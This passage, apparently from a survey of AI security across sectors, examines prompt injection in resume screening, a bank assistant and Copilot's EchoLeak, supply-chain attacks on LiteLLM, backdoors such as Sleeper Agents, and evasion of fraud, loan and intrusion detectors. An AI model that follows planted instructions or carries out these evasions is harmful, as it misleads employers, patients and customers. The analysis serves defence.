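A job applicant needs no special access to attack a model that screens applications, because the applicant writes the whole document that the model reads. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had models rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added text hidden from human readers and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by at least one level. They tested 150 pairs with four kinds of hidden text in four places.

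Success rates depended heavily on the kind of text used. On GPT-4o mini, hidden keywords from the job advertisement succeeded 6.6% of the time, invented work experience 40.0%, and text claiming that the employer had relaxed the requirements 97.5%. More reasoning lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, from about 95% at its lowest reasoning setting to about 21% at a high one. Success rates for a single model in a single sector thus covered most of the range that other studies found between sectors.

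Hiring also lacks an equivalent of the confirmed diagnoses that cancer researchers can use. Three experienced annotators gave the same rating to only 20 of 61 candidates, so Mu and colleagues measured changes in the model's own rating instead of errors. This limits the possible success rate, because an attack cannot raise a candidate who already has the top rating. In a comparison without attacks, a version of DeepSeek R1 gave 34.1% of candidates the top rating, "strong match", while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it to only 1.3%. If those proportions held in the attack tests, no attack could have succeeded for more than about 66% of candidates on DeepSeek, compared with 99% on Gemini.

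The clearest harm is to employers who would pass an unsuitable applicant. All three annotators rejected 19 of the candidates, and without an attack the models agreed 94.7% of the time. Under attack, the models raised 42.2% of these ratings to a potential or strong match. *ResumeShield* (2026), a newer benchmark, applies a similar standard: it counts an attack only if the screening outcome changes, not merely because the CV contains planted text.

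Hiring is unusual in having evidence of real attempts to manipulate AI screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1% for hidden text that appeared intended to influence screening. In one of the two collections of CVs, covering 2019 to 2025, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

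More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden qualifications, such as lists of skills. Explicit instructions to the model appeared in roughly 140 CVs, or seven in every 10,000. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. Much of the hidden text is therefore an old trick against keyword searches.

Hidden keywords were also the least effective attack on most of the models Mu and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the keywords may work better in practice, because many real systems first sort a CV into fields and match them against the advertisement. That step may remove a command to the model but can leave an extra skill in place. The study had no data on whether any of the applicants gained from the keywords.

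### A bank transfer

The evidence from banking differs because the target was a bank's own product. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) identifies bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, as the bank in Blue41's test. In that test, a €0.02 transfer made the assistant show a customer a false login request.

A message like this can mention real payments and appears inside the bank's own app, so it is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. But the attack did not move any money. The customer would still have had to act on the request, and the attacker would have had to use whatever the customer entered. Blue41 and bunq discussed passing fewer transaction details to the model, separating data from instructions, restricting links and monitoring the assistant's behaviour. They later confirmed that the bank's changes had stopped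 the attack.

The case shows that the attack can work on a product with filters. Its success rate is unknown because the security company describes one successful demonstration without saying how many versions failed first. The case also cannot show whether the assistant was easier or harder to attack than a hospital's.

### Text that a vehicle reads

None of the three platforms includes driving. The stickers on road signs described earlier exploit the way an image model processes patterns, and would work even on a model that cannot read. Prompt injection works only if the vehicle or drone uses a model that reads words in its surroundings and bases its actions partly on them. A simple sign classifier that can only choose among labels such as "stop" and "speed limit" cannot follow an instruction.

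The surgical video tests give some idea of how planted text can affect a model that interprets video, but they are a poor substitute for a road test. Brief text had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro than text that stayed on screen, and a car may have a sign in clear view for only a few seconds. The attacker in the surgical tests could also place sharp text directly over the picture, whereas words on a sign change in size and angle as the car approaches. But a road attack would be easier to set up, because anyone can put up a sign without the access needed to tamper with an operating theatre's video. A driving test would also need to measure what the vehicle did, since a model can misdescribe the road without causing a driving error.

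### Why these numbers do not rank the sectors

| Test | Where the attacker's text entered | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | The patient's message, altered on its way to the model | Unsafe recommendations | 94.4% on three small models |
| Cancer images | The image or the text sent with it | Missed tumours, less those missed anyway | 33–67%, depending on the model |
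| Surgical video | Text over the picture throughout | Correct answers | Fell from 65–80% to 16–50% |
| Job applications | The applicant's CV | Ratings that rose | 6.6–97.5% on GPT-4o mini, depending on the attack |
| Bank assistant | The description of a transfer | A false login request | One demonstration |

Medicine has the highest figure if one reads only the first and fourth rows for typical attacks, but medical results differ from each other about as much as they do from results in other sectors. In DTap's medical domain, attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 succeeded 19.1% of the time, while Lee and colleagues reported a figure of 94.4%. Taken separately, these two results would lead to opposite conclusions about hospitals.

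The highest success rates do not necessarily mean the greatest danger, either, because they don't measure how hard it was to get the planted text to the model. The attacker in the medical advice study had to alter a patient's message, while the attacker at bunq needed only two cents.

The harmful goal matters as much as the subject. CAISI's staff tested the same model with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. After 25 tries at each goal, the average had risen only to 80%. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, the average would have reached nearly 100%, so at least one goal must have remained very difficult. A benchmark that happened to use the difficult goals for banks would therefore make banks look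 safe.

*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, measures attacks that have at least a moderate effect separately from those that could cause serious clinical harm. Across 13 models, the two measures did not always rise and fall together. Indirect attacks produced a larger share of moderate failures than direct attacks did. A ranking by attack success could therefore differ from a ranking by harm to patients.

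The software that runs a test can change the result. One AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time in the original version of the test and 31.4% of the time in a new version by Inspect Evals. The model completed about 69% of ordinary tasks in both, so the new version had not simply made the tasks harder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack's success rates were closer, at 7.3% and 8.5%. A 16-point gap between two sectors could therefore be smaller than the gap between two teams' versions of the same test.

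These studies also may not all measure the same weakness. An instruction to ignore a tumour works because the model follows the planted text. An invented guideline, a false job on a CV or a caption denying a bleed can work simply because the model takes false information as true. Separating instructions from data more strictly would help against the first kind of attack but do little against the second. The difference probably matters in hiring, where most real attempts contain no instructions.

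### An experiment that would isolate the sector

To find out how much the sector itself matters, researchers would have to keep the model, the attacks and the agent's permissions the same and change only the material the agent works on. They could build one agent that can read a file, update a record and send a message, then have it handle referral letters in one test, payment records in another and job applications in a third. The documents would have the same length and layout, with the planted text in the same place. The attacker would also have the same goals each time, such as getting the agent to send one confidential record to an outside address.

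The researchers would develop some attacks on each kind of material and try all of them on all three. Invented results might look like this:

| Attacks developed on | Success on medical letters | Success on payment records | Success on job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical letters | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Payment records | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Job applications | 30% | 20% | 35% |

Attacks developed on other material succeed 30% of the time on medical letters and 20% on payment records, so the medical material accounts for 10 percentage points. Attacks developed on the same material as their target have a success rate 10 points higher in every case, which is the gain from adapting the attack. Existing studies don't separate these two effects from each other or from the other differences between the studies.

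The test would need about 290 independent attempts on each kind of material to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30%. Repeating a few attacks many times would not be enough, because repeated attempts with the same text are not independent. Researchers would also need to run the agent without an attack, to find out whether it can do each job, and record whether it opened the document with the planted text. Otherwise, an agent that never reached the attack would appear to have resisted it.

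*DoomArena* separates attacks from environments, which suits this design, and DTap already has simulated services and automatic checks for many kinds of work. Most of the new effort would go into writing matched documents and goals.

If the tests found no difference, a hospital could use a bank's test results instead of having to treat medical text as a separate problem. It would first need to correct for differences between their real assistants, which have different tools and receive text from different people. Because of those differences, hospitals and banks could still face different levels of risk. If the material did matter, an agent would need testing again before it moved from payments to patients, even with the same model and tools.

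## Suppliers and components shared by many sectors

One attack on an AI assistant can affect a hospital, a bank and a law firm that all use it, without having to carry over from one sector to another. Their shared risk depends on which components they have in common, and many organisations do not know all the components they use.

### What organisations share

An AI assistant usually combines parts from several suppliers.

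| Layer | Example | What a flaw could do | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A language model that a bank and a hospital both rent | Make both assistants follow planted instructions | The developer, for all customers at once |
| Pretrained weights | A published model that hospitals download and adapt | Leave a backdoor in every adapted copy | Each organisation with a copy |
| Assistant product | An office assistant that reads email and files | Send private files to an outsider | The vendor, usually for all customers at once |
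| Connector or plug-in | A chat agent with access to sales records | Expose the records of every customer that connected it | The vendor, plus each customer, who must replace its access keys |
| Software library | Code that passes requests to a model | Steal passwords from any computer that installs it | Everyone who installed it |

Organisations that use the same AI model may connect to it through different software. On 11 May 2026, security researchers found a malicious version of the library that the French developer Mistral provides for connecting to its models. LiteLLM, an open-source tool that passes requests to more than 100 model providers, also connects to Mistral's models but does not use that library. LiteLLM (2026) therefore told its users that the attack had not reached them. Two banks renting the same Mistral model could have had different exposure that day if one used Mistral's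 library and the other used LiteLLM.

A plug-in can be just a text file, such as a skill, which contains instructions for an AI agent. Programmers in any sector might download the same skill from a public marketplace. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) edited skills so that, during ordinary programming tasks, coding agents recommended a software package chosen by the attacker. A programmer who accepted the recommendation could install the attacker's code. The edits worked on several open models and different kinds of programming, and tools that scan skills for malicious content had difficulty detecting them.

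### Inherited flaws and shared mistakes

*Homogenisation* means that many applications come to depend on the same few models. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued that everything developers build on a base model inherits that model's defects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) links their argument to earlier work on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many institutions use the same algorithm and so make the same errors.

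Those errors can matter even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that decision-makers can do worse overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. Suppose two employers choose from the same applicants. If they rank the applicants separately, the second may spot a good candidate whom the first missed, but if they share a ranking, the second will miss her too.

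Using different models may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated which model features were associated with more agreement.

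| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra agreement if both have the same base architecture | no estimate | 7.6 points |
| Extra agreement if both are well above average in accuracy | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

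*"Well above average" means one standard deviation.*

On Hugging Face, where many models are adaptations of a few public ones, a common origin mattered more than accuracy in whether two models made the same errors. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. A hospital that switches from one company's leading model to another's may therefore gain little independence. It may also be unable to tell whether the two models are related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

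Agreement does not prove that models share a part, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one expects from independent models, and that some questions are simply harder than others. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 75% of mistaken models and the other two attract 12.5% each, two unrelated models will agree

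0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59%

of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who were all filling the same job and each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Random ranking is an odd standard, though, because 20 employers with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%.

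Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that monoculture can do harm, which is consistent with the later paper's argument that it usually does less harm than critics suppose.

All this work concerns ordinary mistakes, and two models that make the same mistakes may still resist attacks very differently. Measurements of shared mistakes are a reason to test a second supplier's model before relying on it as a backup, but they do not show how often one attack would defeat both.

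### How much the copies differ

Organisations rarely use a base model unchanged. They may train it further on their own examples (*fine-tuning*), give it their own instructions and limit what it can read or do. Two products that run the same model may then resist attacks very differently, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in a coding environment and a graphical interface.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested part of their own argument and found that models trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Results for models adapted from the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted them. Adapted models therefore do not automatically inherit a foundation model's ordinary defects.

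A deliberately planted flaw can be harder to remove. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put a backdoor into a model for US road signs and then retrained it for Swedish ones. The trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in a pretrained language model that still worked after it was fine-tuned to detect spam, abusive comments or the sentiment of a review. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further training meant to make the models safe did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

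Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, so the experiments do not measure how often base models contain one. They do show that a bank should not count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. The bank's limits on what the assistant can do are more useful, because they hold whether or not the backdoor survives fine-tuning. For example, a model without access to the payment system cannot send a payment, even if it has a backdoor.

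### Attacks on shared assistants and connectors

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, which told it to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

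The attack targeted the AI itself, although it also relied on ordinary software to load the image. Aim Security published its findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, so there are no known victims in any sector. But the same email could have worked on a hospital or a law firm with little change beyond its subject, which would need to match questions employees were likely to ask.

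Other shared products have had similar flaws. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes GeminiJack, in which instructions hidden in a shared document or calendar entry made Google's search assistant for businesses leak data. It also describes a July 2025 attack in which the attacker tampered with ordinary software to get an instruction to the model. An update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, told the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud data, and every programmer who installed the update received that instruction. Amazon released a corrected version two days later.

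Thieves stole company data through Salesloft Drift without having to give a model any instructions. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves had stolen Drift's access tokens, the digital keys to those accounts. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

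Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Those that came forward included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, but companies that announce a theft are not a representative sample, so they are weak evidence of which sectors suffered most. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the thieves fooled the chat agent. They would have got the same data if Drift had been a simple web form with the same access.

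Access rights limited the damage. The thieves also obtained tokens for Drift's email feature, which let them into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

The best-documented compromise of an AI component in 2026, that of LiteLLM, began with Trivy, a non-AI tool that programmers use to scan their software for security flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent exploited a mistake in Trivy's setup in late February and took a powerful access token. Trivy's owner replaced its credentials, but not completely, and on 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish malicious versions of the scanner. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new release, and on 24 March malicious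 versions of LiteLLM appeared.

Those versions of LiteLLM stole passwords and keys from the computers they were installed on. One ran whenever the programming language Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. People could also install it without noticing, because other popular AI tools install LiteLLM as one of their parts.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI, the site that distributed the library, blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 normally for LiteLLM. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. The number of organisations that downloaded the malicious versions must be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems can install the same library many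 times a day.

In August, news reports put the number of exposed organisations at about 2,500. SOCRadar, a security company, examined records for 2,188 of them and found that 2,085, or 95%, showed signs of data collection before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The first record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious build of Trivy, a security scanner. Most of what became known as an AI breach therefore probably came through Trivy. The types of keys exposed are consistent with this, since 321 of the organisations had exposed keys for Amazon's cloud and only 157 had exposed a key for OpenAI's models.

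The list covers many sectors, including Krungthai Bank, the insurer Munich Re, the drug company Regeneron, the railway Deutsche Bahn, FedEx and the tractor maker John Deere. SOCRadar calls this exposure because a captured file does not show that anybody used the keys in it. But Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack.

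Paganini (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, reports an estimate by another security company, Resecurity, that technology was the most affected sector, followed by finance and insurance and then health care. This ranking does not establish that banks were more vulnerable than hospitals, because banks may run more of the automated software projects that the malware searched, and the ranking does not adjust for that. It also attributes all the exposure to LiteLLM.

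On 21 October attackers attacked LiteLLM again, this time through its own release system. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that a malicious version was available from PyPI for less than two hours. It was also available as a Docker image, a ready-made package, for about two and a half hours. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites a count of about 49,000 downloads and traces the attack to a key that a developer had published by mistake in May. The team noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. Because LiteLLM's own system had built and signed the malicious version, a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

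Differences between copies of LiteLLM also protected some users in the two attacks. In March, the official Docker image was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. In October, customers who fetched the latest Docker image got the malware, but business customers with a private version did not. An organisation that kept to an older, tested version of LiteLLM would have avoided both malicious releases. So would one that followed PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing anything new, although waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

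Neither attack on LiteLLM targeted a model. The models behind it kept working normally while the malware copied the keys to them, and even perfect resistance to prompt injection in a model would have made no difference. To find out whether such an attack could reach it, a hospital needs a list of its software, including the parts that other software installs. Success rates from AI security research don't measure this risk.

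### Ten firms and one supplier

Sharing a supplier can leave each firm's own risk unchanged and still make a disaster much more likely. Suppose that each of ten firms has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the firms are independent, the chance that all ten fall in the same year is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or about one in ten trillion. If all ten depend entirely on one supplier, and an attack on that supplier compromises them all, the chance is 5%. The expected number of victims is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 either way.

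In practice, an attack on a supplier does not compromise every customer, because customers use different versions and grant different access. In a third case that allows for this, the supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised, and if it is, each customer has a separate 50% chance of becoming a victim. Each firm's risk is still 5%.

| | Independent firms | One supplier, all customers hit | One supplier, each customer hit half the time |
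|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no victims | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.006% | 5% | 6.2% |
| Chance of all ten | 10⁻¹³ | 5% | 0.01% |

The differences between customers nearly eliminate the chance that all ten are compromised in the same year, but they slightly raise the chance that five or more are. This is because the supplier has to be compromised more often for each firm's risk to stay at 5%.

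A single bank has little reason to care which column it is in, since its own risk is 5% in all of them. It might well prefer the shared supplier if that supplier's security is better than its own. If joining cut each firm's risk from 5% to 2%, the expected number of victims would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but in the second column the chance of losing all ten firms at once would still be 2%. That chance matters more to people who depend on the whole group. For example, patients can go to another hospital if one has to shut down its systems, but not if every hospital in the region has done so.

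### What financial authorities have said

Several financial authorities, which oversee firms as a group, have raised the problem. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could create risks for the financial system if one of them failed and its customers could not switch quickly. It also warned that a weakness common to widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. Better security at the suppliers would help with the first problem but not the second, which can occur without an attack.

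The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, discussed dependence on generative AI suppliers in an October 2025 report on how to monitor the technology. Most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring, and gaps in the data made it hard for them to see who depended on whom.

In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers, which brings them under direct European oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many firms rent language models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This kind of oversight relies on banks' contracts with their suppliers. A bank can install the free version of LiteLLM without a contract, or receive it inside another tool without knowing, so a regulator that asked the bank for a list of its suppliers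 might never learn that the bank uses LiteLLM.

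## What an attacker can change in each sector

An attacker can make any pixel in a photograph slightly brighter or darker without affecting the others, and the result is still a photograph. An attacker has less freedom with a loan application, because some entries follow from others and the bank checks some against documents. The rules that an input must follow to be valid are called *domain constraints*. They affect the third premise for carrying an attack over, that the attacker can make the necessary change, and they restrict attackers much more in some sectors than in others.

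### Real objects and the numbers a model receives

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two places where an attack can happen. The *problem space* contains the real objects, such as programs, loan applications or network traffic. The *feature space* contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. Software turns each object *z* into a list *x*, written *φ(z) = x*.

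An image is almost the same as the list of numbers a model receives, since those numbers are its pixel values. An attacker can compute a list that fools the model and save it as a picture. For a phone app, the numbers may record which permissions it requests and which functions it calls. An attacker may know which list would pass as harmless, but still has to write an app that produces it, and such an app may not exist.

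One change can also force others. Suppose an attacker wants to add a function call that the detector associates with harmless apps. The call needs valid inputs and supporting code, which change other numbers the detector receives. If *x* is the app's original numbers, *δ* is the change the attacker wanted and *η* is the *side effects*, the detector receives *x + δ + η*. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who generally can't calculate them in advance for software.

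Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for an attack on real objects:

1. Available changes: the attacker is able to make the change. They may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
2. Preserved meaning: the altered object still does what the attacker needs. Malware that no longer steals anything is useless to a thief.
3. Plausibility: a person who inspects the object finds nothing odd about it.
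4. Survival of preprocessing: the change is still there after ordinary software has cleaned the input, for example by compressing an image or deleting code that never runs.

They also prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space, the numbers the model receives. If no change to those numbers could fool a bank's model, no real application could either, though failing to find such a change doesn't prove that none exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every number to any permitted value, as with pixels. But a bank that finds a successful attack on the numbers still doesn't know whether an applicant could carry it out.

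### Five fields on a loan application

In this invented example, an applicant asks for €10,800 over 36 months. Interest is left out to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Field | Value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | The bank checks it against payslips |
| Existing debt repayments | €300 a month | The bank gets it from a credit bureau |
| Amount requested | €10,800 | The applicant |
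| Term | 36 months | The applicant, who can choose 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 |
| Share of income spent on debt | 25% | The bank's software calculates it from the other four |

The share is (300 + 10,800 / 36) / 2,400 = 25%. The bank's model gives 2 risk points for each percentage point of the share and 1 point for every 4 months of the term. The bank approves applications with 52 points or fewer. This application has 2 × 25 + 36 / 4 = 59 points, so the bank refuses it.

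The attack is easy in feature space, where lowering the share to 20% and leaving everything else alone gives 2 × 20 + 9 = 49 points. But the applicant can't set the share directly. To bring it down to 20%, they would have to choose a 60-month term, which cuts the new repayment to €180 a month. As a side effect, the longer term adds 6 points, for a total of 2 × 20 + 15 = 55, and the bank still refuses.

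If each field could go up, go down or stay the same, there would be 3⁵ − 1 = 242 ways to change the application. The rules remove nearly all of them:

| Rule | Kinds of change left |
|---|---|
| No rules | 242 |
| The share follows from the other four fields | 80 |
| The bank verifies income and existing debts | 8 |
| The applicant needs at least €10,800 | 5 |
| The score has to fall to 52 or below | 0 |

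This protection depends on the bank's checks. If the bank stopped looking at payslips, the applicant would only need to claim an income of €2,800. The applicant may also be able to get round the rules by requesting €8,640 over 48 months, which scores exactly 52, and trying to borrow the remaining €2,160 from another lender before the first loan appears on their credit record.

### How often attacks break the rules

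A standard attack from image research often produces impossible inputs when applied to other kinds of data. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, tested this on records of network connections and phishing websites. They had no complete list of the rules that real records follow, so they used a program to infer them from the data. The program started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted any that a real record broke, leaving 5,330 rules for connections and 1,995 for websites. One rule was that a rejected connection must have zero bytes sent.

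Up to 82% of the altered inputs broke at least one rule. The researchers tried to repair these inputs by changing a few more entries, and counted any they couldn't repair as failed attacks. This restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy on the phishing data. But some of the rules may describe what is usual rather than what is possible, since a small number of genuine records that the program had not yet seen also broke them.

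An attack designed for such data repeatedly changed whichever single entry had the most influence, instead of nudging every entry. After ten steps, at most 10% of its inputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack. The researchers could repair almost all of its invalid inputs. But they did not turn the altered numbers back into real traffic or websites, so even an input that followed every rule might have been hard to produce.

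### Network traffic

Companies use intrusion detectors to find attacks in their network traffic. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that fooling these detectors is much harder than fooling an image model. Attackers control the packets they send but not the replies, and detectors often use the number, size and timing of replies. Changing the destination address would send the attack to the wrong computer. Outsiders also rarely know which features a detector uses, and they don't normally see its output.

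The two researchers looked for published attacks that avoid these problems and found a drawback in each of the three most practical ones:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind padding | Adds 1–100 random bytes to packets | The attacker gets no feedback, and the padding can make the traffic easier to detect |
| Side channel | Infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor use | These signs also vary with network load, and watching them takes time |
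| Surrogate model | Changes the duration, packet count and size of traffic from infected computers | The test gave the attacker half of the target's training data |

The side-channel attack comes from *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), which reports that it evades detection with minimal interaction.

Retraining a detector can also make attacks less effective. elShehaby and Matrawy computed attacks on three detectors and retrained the detectors the next day on ordinary data. All three were then more than 90% accurate against attacks based on the previous day's models. The test covered only three days of one dataset, and it provides little evidence about attackers who can keep their surrogate model up to date.

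Using fewer features may also help. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same researchers tested about 2,200 configurations with between 12 and 123 input features. Attacks generally succeeded more often on models with more features, although some models with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30. One likely reason for the overall trend is that each feature the attacker can change adds a little to the attack's total effect. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the features directly, a setup the researchers call intentionally generous.

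Other researchers argue that such attacks can be practical. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) describes a way to alter real traffic automatically without changing its function, using very little knowledge of the detector. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes an attack that also changes real packets, and reports a success rate of over 96.65% against six detectors in 80 scenarios.

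"Hard-label" means that the attacker sees only the detector's final answer for each attempt. An outsider may not get even that. An attacker may notice a failed connection if the network blocks flagged traffic, but may learn nothing if the detector only alerts staff. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much feedback the attacker receives than about whether an attacker can alter packets without breaking them.

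Many tests change a model's input features rather than the underlying data, so they don't show whether an attacker could make those changes in practice. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that some of its changes may not correspond to any possible traffic. *PLAA* (2026), which alters packets, says that methods adapted from image research often have low success rates or prevent the original attack from achieving its purpose.

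### Fraud, accounts and share trading

A high transfer rate between fraud models may be weak evidence of what a fraudster can do. According to Zeng and colleagues, Foka and colleagues altered card payments to fool one type of fraud model, which then caught 56% of frauds instead of 92%. The changes carried over with 94% effectiveness to a different type of model trained on the same data. But most of the fields in this dataset were mathematical mixtures of the original ones, and the attack changed the mixtures directly. A fraudster can choose an amount, a shop and a time of day, but may find no combination that produces the required mixtures.

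An attacker can change a list of transactions more easily. The survey reports that Fursov and colleagues fooled models more than 80% of the time by changing only one or two transactions in a customer's history, without access to the model's internals. One of their methods adds transactions to the end of the history, which a customer could do by buying something. The customer would still have to be able to make and afford the purchase.

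Company accounts have stricter rules. The balance sheet has to add up, and this year's figures have to agree with last year's. Raff and colleagues tried to make a company's earnings per share look higher while lowering a score that accountants use to detect manipulation. Zeng and colleagues report that the attack achieved both aims about 50% of the time in simulations without breaking the accounting rules. The attacker needed access to the model, and the test did not include an independent audit.

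The rules can also have different effects within one sector. The survey describes an attack on models that predict prices from an exchange's list of buy and sell orders. The attacker had a limited budget, could add orders only for whole shares, and could not change prices directly. Shares with a high price and little trading were harder to attack, because whole-share orders allowed only coarse changes. A bank that uses the same model for two companies' shares could therefore face a different risk for each.

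### Attacks designed to follow the rules

Constraints may slow attackers without stopping them. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four of their conditions. They copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and placed it behind tests that always fail, so the new code never runs. They made these tests hard to recognise for software that removes unused code. Each copied piece could add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

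Whenever the software successfully built the altered app, the attack fooled both a well-known research detector and a version its designers had strengthened. Beating the strengthened version required changing more features, but the finished apps were much the same by measures such as size. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter. The attacker knew everything about the detector, so the result shows that an attack was possible within the rules but doesn't show that an outsider would have found one.

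*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes attacks on other kinds of files. A single misplaced byte can break a Windows program, but the file format contains unused and loosely defined parts that an attacker can fill. To get past a spam filter, an attacker can add harmless words or misspell suspicious ones, as long as the recipient can still understand the message.

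| Input | Changes that researchers have used | What has to stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A small change to any pixel | What a person sees |
| Spam email | Extra words and misspellings | The message to the recipient |
| Android app | Code from harmless apps that never runs | The malicious function |
| Windows program | Content in unused or loosely defined parts of the file | Everything the program needs to run |
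| Traffic from infected computers | Duration, packet count and size | A valid connection and the attacker's commands |
| Company accounts | Reported figures | The links between the accounts |

The Android result doesn't carry over easily to lending, because a malware author can add almost any amount of harmless code, while the applicant in the loan example can change only two fields. In a new sector, an attacker would first look for parts of the input that the model uses but nobody checks.

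### Steering models

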